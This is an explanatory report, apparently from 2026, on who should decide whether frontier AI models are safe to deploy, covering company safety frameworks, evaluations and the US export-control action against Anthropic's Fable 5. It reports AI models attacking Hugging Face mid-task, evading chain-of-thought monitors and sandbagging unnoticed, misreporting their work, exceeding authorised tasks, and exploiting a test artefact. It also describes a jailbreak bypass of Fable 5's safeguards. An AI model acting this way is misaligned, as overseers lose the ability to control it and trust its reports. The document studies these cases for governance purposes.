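# Who should decide whether frontier AI models are safe to deploy

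## What does deciding that a model is safe to deploy involve?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, programming and operating a computer. The best-known frontier models come from three American companies: OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). The skills that make these models useful can also make them dangerous. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in. So before a company puts a new model into use, someone has to examine the evidence about its dangers and make the deployment decision, which settles whether anyone may use the model, who may use it and on what conditions.

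*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. The definition includes no numerical threshold for "unlikely", and much of the difficulty in deciding whether a model is safe to deploy starts with that omission.

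An evaluation is a test or study of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards work. A safeguard is a measure that limits harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or restricting who gets access. Patricia Paskov, who directs standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that developers test a model, fix problems and test again before deciding on a release (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). The developer then often publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, although NPR notes that it can contain little about how the testers reached their results.

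A threshold is a level of capability or risk, written down in advance, that triggers a required action. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open routes that did not exist before. At High, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model, and at Critical it also needs them during development. Both requirements depend on someone deciding what counts as sufficient.

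### The stages of deployment

Companies usually release a model in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the model runs in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside. During internal deployment, the company's employees use it for practical work and can connect it to the internet and the company's chat system, code and infrastructure, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

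Harm can therefore come before any release. In July 2026 an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while trying to complete a task. The next month, OpenAI said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases, even though companies often use their most advanced systems internally first.

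The next stage is giving selected partners access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Instead of releasing it generally, Anthropic gave it to members of Project Glasswing, a scheme for repairing flaws in the world's most important software. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* lists JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft among the members. Westword's *White House Wants to Vet Powerful AI Models for Risks* reports that about 50 organisations have access.

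With public access, anyone can use the model through an app or through an interface that lets other software send it requests. The company still keeps the weights (the numerical parameters that the model learned in training and needs in order to run) on servers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, add a filter overnight or switch the model off.

A developer that publishes the weights gives up those powers. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. If an ordinary public release turns out to be a mistake, the company can stop further damage by closing access once it notices. It cannot do that after releasing the weights, which is a reason to ask for stronger evidence before that step than before any other.

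### Five tasks inside one decision

"Deciding that a model is safe" covers five pieces of work, and a different person or body can hold each of them.

1. Setting the standard: someone says beforehand how much danger is too much, and in what units.
2. Producing evidence: testers run evaluations, attack the safeguards and collect records of incidents.
3. Interpreting the evidence: someone works out what the results imply outside the test. Who would misuse the model, what could they already do without it, and which safeguards would stop them? Some developers set out the reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting.
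4. Accepting the remaining risk: safeguards never remove all danger, so someone judges that what is left is tolerable given the benefits, and answers for that judgement.
5. Checking or revoking the decision later: someone watches the model in use, tests it again, and narrows or withdraws access if the earlier judgement no longer holds.

Some older industries have standards that set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues, who give these figures, contrast them with frontier AI, where developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. A capability threshold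 describes what a model can do but includes no estimate of how often someone will come to harm as a result.

A government can block releases before anyone has done the first task, which is to set a standard. In June 2026 the United States government was in effect holding back new frontier models without a written standard for them to meet. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written by a former White House staffer, predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until a standard existed, because they did not know what would reassure them. By contrast, De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) recalls that under export-control law the government published technical limits, such as bit lengths for encryption, so that companies could work out their obligations, and kept only its methods of assessment secret.

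A vague standard also gives power to whoever interprets it. According to Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Google reported in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had passed an "early warning" threshold for cyberattacks, and thought a revised version might reach the critical level within months. Google's own staff judged whether the model had come too close to that level, which is a matter of interpretation.

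### Who can say no

The people involved in a release often look alike to outsiders because they all examine the model or the company and write something down. They differ in whether they have the power to stop the release.

An evaluator measures and reports, an auditor compares a company's practices and claims with a stated standard, and an adviser recommends a course of action. A company can hear all three and still release the model. Only the decision-maker can block the release, unless a law or contract gives someone else that power. For example, if a company may not release a model without a clean audit, the auditor can block the release by withholding one, and is therefore also a decision-maker.

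The voluntary commitment that the White House and leading AI companies announced in autumn 2026 includes an outside auditor. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the auditor examines whether a company has adopted internal controls and empowered a team to run them, but does not approve particular models. A plan for federal review that the White House was weighing in May 2026 had a similar gap, since a poor result would not necessarily have blocked a release. Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. That is somewhat too strong, because a company may well fix a fault that a reviewer finds, though the company decides whether to do so.

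### An example: three successes in ten

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, served as an evaluator of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested with early access from Anthropic. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the institute's job was to find out whether the model was a meaningful step up in hacking ability and where the risk lay.

One of the AI Security Institute's tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from scouting to complete takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

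Three successes in ten attempts is 30%, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the underlying success rate. The standard way to measure this uncertainty is an exact binomial interval, which assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same unknown chance of success, p. The lower limit is 6.7%, the value of p at which three or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 65.2%, the value at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 7% to 65%, so the model might usually fail or might succeed about two times in three. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 21% and 40%.

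Even an exact success rate would need a lot of interpretation. At 7%, the low end of the range, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts with no penalty for failure has about an even chance of getting through at least once. Failures carried no penalty in the simulation, which had no active defenders and no consequences for setting off alarms. On a well-guarded network, the first clumsy attempt might lead the defenders to shut the intruder out. Whether 7% is reassuring therefore depends on how defenders would respond to failed attempts, which the test did not measure.

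The AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access, but could not "say for sure" whether it could attack well-defended ones. Estimating harm also requires knowing how many organisations are weakly defended, how attackers first get in and how fast defenders can repair their systems. That takes expert judgement, and informed people disagreed. Anthropic thought the model was dangerous enough to justify an initiative worth more than $100 million. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests and that its launch brought no catastrophe. The reply has some force, but the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence of low risk, because it could also be explained by effective safeguards on GPT-5.5 or by attackers being slow to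 adopt a new tool.

The evidence was also soon out of date. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for that result, 26% to 88%, overlaps widely with the earlier one, so chance alone could account for the rise from three to six. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. Together, the results suggest a real improvement, and anyone who had accepted the risk in April had reason to reassess it.

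Neither publication contains a verdict on whether Anthropic should release the model, and more testing could not have supplied one. Even if the institute had run ten thousand attempts against defended networks and measured the success rate precisely, someone would still have had to decide whether that rate was too high.

### Why "safe" is partly a value judgement

Deciding that a model is safe to deploy involves estimating what it can do, how likely people are to misuse it and how bad the results would be. These are matters of fact, however uncertain. It also involves a judgement about how much of that danger to accept in return for the benefits. Anthropic found the danger from Mythos Preview acceptable for about 50 organisations that would use the model to repair software, but not for the general public, because the users and the benefits differed. Westword reports that the White House objected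 when Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access. They disagreed about how much danger to accept, and a better test of the model's hacking ability would not by itself have settled that.

Values also affect questions that look technical. If nobody knows whether a model could break into a well-defended system, a decision-maker who demands proof of safety will hold the model back, while one who demands proof of danger will release it, even if both read the test correctly. Choosing a baseline also involves values. Many developers ask how much risk a model adds to what existing models already pose, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that total danger can then climb unnoticed, because each release looks like a small step from the last. They also find no settled way to add up different kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks and discrimination, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk should rule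 out an otherwise acceptable model.

Setting a precise threshold still requires a value judgement. If a rule barred the public release of any model that completes a certain simulation in more than one attempt in ten, a tester could decide almost alone whether a model may be released, but the person who chose one in ten would have made the value judgement. In aviation, the regulator makes that judgement by setting the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every company, and it has long experience to draw on. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares today's AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s and sees little expectation that anyone can truly certify a model as safe.

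Deciding that a frontier model is safe to deploy takes both skill at testing and the authority to accept a risk on behalf of the people who would bear the harm, many of whom have never used such a model. Being good at testing doesn't give anyone that authority, and an elected official who has it may not know what three successes in ten test attempts imply. Newman and colleagues conclude that private companies "must not be the only ones deciding" what is safe enough, and point out that food and medicine makers are not the sole judges of their own products.

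OpenAI has written that whether to go ahead with AI that improves itself must depend on "informed democratic choices", in a post covered by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. It has also said that society should decide how far superintelligent systems may surpass human intelligence, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Both statements concern systems that do not exist yet. For the models that companies were already releasing, Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 no established way for anyone to validate, before release, a developer's decision to accept the risk.

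## Who decides inside the companies today?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to release a frontier model after a committee makes a recommendation. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, sets these rules. Anthropic has a comparable policy, which gives its board and an outside trust a vote in one kind of case.

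### How a release moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's process starts with automated tests. The company sets a score for each test in advance, and a model that reaches it may have crossed the High or Critical threshold. The results go to a committee called the Safety Advisory Group. The company's leadership appoints its members and chair.

The group decides whether the results show that the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a closer look, such as simulated attacks by experts, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. The scores don't bind the group, because the framework calls for a judgement on all the evidence, including any doubts about the tests. OpenAI also treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later get more out of it than the testers did.

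If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also examines a safeguards report, which lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing or propose tighter conditions. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

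| Body at OpenAI | Role in a release | Limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges capabilities and safeguards, then recommends | Leadership can decide without it |
| Chief executive or designate | Accepts the remaining risk and makes the final decision | The board may reverse the decision |
| Board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions, demands reports, and may reverse a decision or order a different course | The framework does not require its approval before a release |

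The framework requires OpenAI to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, but it has no rule about recording dissent. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a divided group could make a recommendation that looks unanimous. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy or problems with how the company applies it, but a member who simply thinks a risk is too high has no guaranteed way to tell the chief executive or the board.

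The board's influence over a release depends on how closely it watches the company. Jay Peters reported for The Verge in 2024 that company leaders would brief OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee would have authority to delay launches. Because the company doesn't need the committee's approval, a release goes ahead unless the directors choose to stop it.

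New laws have made OpenAI explain more of its reasoning about risk, but they have not changed who decides whether to deploy a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, commits it to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that conclusion. The framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who makes deployment decisions.

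### GPT-6 Astra: released at the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined under these rules that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had said in the Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work.

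On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The release began two days later, and OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, mentions a revised framework. OpenAI seems to have made its first decision about a Critical model under rules it had planned to improve beforehand.

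OpenAI had to use judgement to conclude that Astra had reached Critical, because some of the tests were no longer informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company retired two older cyber tests because models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be useful for comparing them. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from its training.

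The company therefore built a version with more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended web browser, and it escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. These results make the Critical finding convincing, even if the perfect score on ExploitBench adds little.

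The evidence on safeguards was more mixed. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though OpenAI also runs filters and monitors accounts as further protection.

Another test checked whether the models would attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, as OpenAI's agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to clarify how the test related to Astra's training and to the incident. It added that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

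Astra was worse than Sol in one important way, which is that it was harder to monitor. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it did so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

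Someone at OpenAI decided that better behaviour outweighed weaker monitoring. It may have been the right decision, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the unfavourable result. But in both announcements, OpenAI writes only of what "we" believe. It doesn't identify the person who accepted the risk or disclose what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

OpenAI also chose the scores that would count as dangerous. It introduced three new tests to find out whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, and set provisional thresholds for them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all three thresholds. On one test, in which a model predicts how changes to a protein affect its function, the threshold was 0.60 and Astra's best score was 0.40.

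The survey brought in outside knowledge, but OpenAI decided what to do with the answers. The system card published the thresholds and scores together, so readers couldn't check that OpenAI had set the thresholds first. The score on the protein test was far enough from the threshold that a slightly stricter one would have given the same result. A closer score would have given readers more reason to suspect that OpenAI had chosen the threshold to fit it.

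### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

Less than a month later OpenAI made the opposite decision. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In some internal tests the model inaccurately described what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

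Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision, saying that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off" and that the model had fallen short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. These are problems with behaviour, whereas the High and Critical thresholds measure capability. A model can therefore fail OpenAI's internal review even if it is no better at hacking than the one already on sale.

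The decision shows that a developer can choose to withhold its own model. It came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an improvement and kept its flagship. It would probably have given up far more by withholding the first Astra.

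Outsiders also can't tell how strict the standard was. The new model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal's original report did not name them. Without knowing the tests, the scores and the pass mark, outsiders can't work out whether a slightly better model would have passed, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard when a competitor was ahead.

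### Anthropic and the pledge it dropped

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy linked levels of capability to the safeguards a model would need. A May 2025 version also committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer to help carry out the policy.

Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

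A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, less careful developers may end up with the same dangerous capabilities. But companies are under the most pressure to cut corners in a close race, when none of them has a significant lead. The new condition therefore releases Anthropic from pausing in the situation where a voluntary pause would be hardest.

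The new version adds some oversight in return. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the Risk Reports that Anthropic must now produce. These assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is the part the new model adds. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, it needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

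Suppose three rival models can already carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. A fourth model with the same ability may add little danger, even if the total is already intolerable. Anthropic could publish a report calling the industry's overall risk unacceptable and still release the fourth model. The policy makes that reasoning public and requires more people to agree to it, but it does not stop the release.

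OpenAI may similarly lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The conditions don't include board approval, so Anthropic's rules are stricter about who has to agree.

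Google and Meta have also published safety frameworks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many leading companies promised to publish such frameworks and to set thresholds for intolerable risk with input from "trusted actors". In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the policies shared several elements, including conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight. But Newman and colleagues found the methods ambiguous that year and saw no real accountability to anyone outside the companies.

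### The case for leaving the decision with the developer

Developers know their models best. They have watched them throughout training, can test versions without trained refusals and can read the full records of each test. Those records can reveal flaws that an outsider who saw only the scores would have little reason to suspect. On one of OpenAI's older biology tests, a model had to pick out which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Staff who read the records found that some earlier versions of the model had used a label left in the test environment to work out that there was one right answer. OpenAI retired the test partly for that reason.

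However, a company can share much of this knowledge with outsiders. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, a version of Astra without its usual refusals. The developer's knowledge is a good reason for the developer to produce and explain the evidence, but a weaker reason for it to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

A better argument for letting companies decide is that they can act quickly. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI suspended much of its research computing and then paused part of its training for two weeks. It also built a monitoring system that is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. A government office or an outside panel would struggle to act that fast.

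But a release is usually less urgent than an emergency stop. Delaying a release does harm, including to defenders who could use the model to repair software, but waiting a few weeks for permission is much less serious than waiting a few weeks to shut down a model that is attacking someone's computers. A company could keep the power to stop a model immediately but need someone else's agreement to release one.

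Supporters of company control can also argue that it makes responsibility clear, because a company that makes the decision can't blame a regulator for approving a bad release. OpenAI's framework assigns the final decision to the chief executive or a designate, which is clearer than spreading it across several committees. That clarity would be more useful if the company named the decision-maker for each release and published the advice that person received.

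### The case against

A company that profits from a release has a reason to interpret uncertain evidence favourably, even if everyone involved is honest, because an unfavourable reading would delay the release and its revenue by months. In its framework, OpenAI also tells the Safety Advisory Group to aim for recommendations that are as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks, so the group has to consider disruption to the business while it judges the danger.

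Companies can reply that they have made large sacrifices for safety. OpenAI paused training, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. These examples count against the idea that companies always put commercial interests ahead of safety. They can't show how often companies do so, because a company has much more reason to announce the releases it stopped than the ones it approved over its advisers' objections.

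Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not be making the decision. On this view, a good outcome does not show that the arrangement is sound, because the same person could have released the model without the public having any say.

Companies can also change their own safety rules. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership makes the decision, as with releases. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks, saying it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. Anthropic also removed its pledge to pause.

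The staff who apply the rules depend on the same leadership. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, in August 2026 and moved its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). That page is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence of how the change affected safety work, and other teams may do the job equally well. But OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to reorganise, and it did so in the same month that it was deciding whether its first Critical model was safe enough.

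Companies need some freedom to change their rules. If OpenAI had been unable to replace its saturated cyber tests, it would have judged Astra with tests that no longer measured anything useful. But replacing a saturated test is different from weakening a promise, so a company could let its scientists update the tests and require the board or an outside body to approve any change that permits more risk.

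Neither company goes that far for every change. When OpenAI makes a material update to its legal framework, it presents the update to the board's safety committee for oversight and publishes its reasons within 30 days of the update. The new rules may already be in force by then. Publication lets critics object and makes it harder to weaken the rules unnoticed, but the company that benefits from the change still makes the decision.

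## What powers do governments have over a release, and how have they used them?

Governments differ mainly in when they can act. China makes companies register a generative AI service before offering it to the public, while the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model once it is on the market. The United States has no general law on releasing frontier models, but in June 2026 its Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models out of use three days after their launch. Britain tests models but has no power to block them.

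| Government | Before a public release | After a release | Standard that companies can read in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | Export controls, on disputed legal grounds | Classified benchmark and a review framework that officials kept private |
| European Union | Duties to assess and reduce risk, but no approval needed | Commission can test a model and restrict, withdraw or recall it | AI Act and Code of Practice, though companies choose their own risk limits |
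| China | Security assessment and registration for many public services | Regulators can order corrections or suspend a service | Technical standard with pass marks, mostly about content |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing | Voluntary testing | None |

### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem.

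On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

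The government and Anthropic disagree about what came before the letter. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government imposed export controls as a last resort (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Sacks thought the bypass was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic complained that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

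Anthropic also argued that the bypass exposed no special capability. It reported that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model. But Anthropic had an interest in this comparison because it wanted Fable 5 back on sale. The comparison also covers only the results the Amazon researchers obtained, and a skilled attacker might have got more out of the same method.

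Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic worked with officials and Amazon on a fix. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests and blocks them. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

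Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported from the letter that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The government thus used a dispute about one weakness to gain influence over models Anthropic had not yet built.

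### Who judged the danger, and by what standard

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, gave the fullest official account when he testified to a House committee in July. He said the order rested on an evaluation of the model's risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's responsibility.

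The government did have technical experts, but Kessler did not explain what they had found before 12 June or whether they had recommended the order. If Anthropic has described CAISI's opinion correctly, the experts thought well of the safeguards that Lutnick considered inadequate. Neither side need have made a technical mistake, because a very strong safeguard can still leave more risk than a minister will accept. In that case, Lutnick's tolerance for risk would have mattered more to the outcome than CAISI's tests. Kessler confirmed that the order had no interagency review and that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

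Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, says he did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The order was also much broader than this reason required, since it applied to a Canadian programmer as well as a Russian intelligence officer.

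He was no more specific about what it would take to lift the controls. In the letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he determined that appropriate safeguards were in place for the approved users. When he ended the controls, he wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Another developer could not tell from either statement how resistant its safeguards would need to be.

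Part of the difficulty is that nobody has an agreed scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and which scores a bypass on four points:

- how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

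The scale would help officials explain their decisions and help companies predict them. But the first criterion would have favoured Anthropic in its own dispute, because a bypass scores low if weaker models can already do what it unlocks. A government that adopted the scale would have good reason to let someone other than the developer do the scoring.

### Export controls as a way to stop a release

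The Commerce Department can privately inform a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) finds the tool familiar but the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

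Using a model over the internet may not legally count as an export, because the user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. The Commerce Department had long treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it.

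Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework plausible. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answers might qualify if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers. The government could also argue that foreign companies copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on huge numbers of its answers. The essay questions this argument too, because existing rules do not treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as a release of it.

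Export controls would be a poor way to decide on releases even if courts upheld them. They restrict access by nationality, even though the danger from a bypass depends on what the user does with it. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could lawfully have kept serving Fable 5 to every American, including criminals, without fixing the weakness. The order also cut off foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped to fix it.

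Anthropic had few ways to appeal. It could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had just imposed the requirement. It could also sue, but Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary rules for judicial review of government agencies. A challenger's best arguments are therefore that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order. A week later Lutnick lifted the controls.

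Without a published standard or an independent review, improper motives are hard to rule out. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. In August a judge called the Pentagon's measures illegal and baseless (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026), but that ruling concerned a separate dispute, not Fable 5.

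The evidence that the export order was retaliation is circumstantial. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, which supports the suspicion. But it also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 that month, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

The best defence of the order is its speed. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, hearings and consultations could have left it open to attackers for months. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it uses a transparent and fair legal process. One way to combine speed with fair process would be to let officials suspend a model at once, then require them to justify the suspension within days to someone outside the department. Officials were not required to provide that justification in the Fable 5 case.

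### The June executive order

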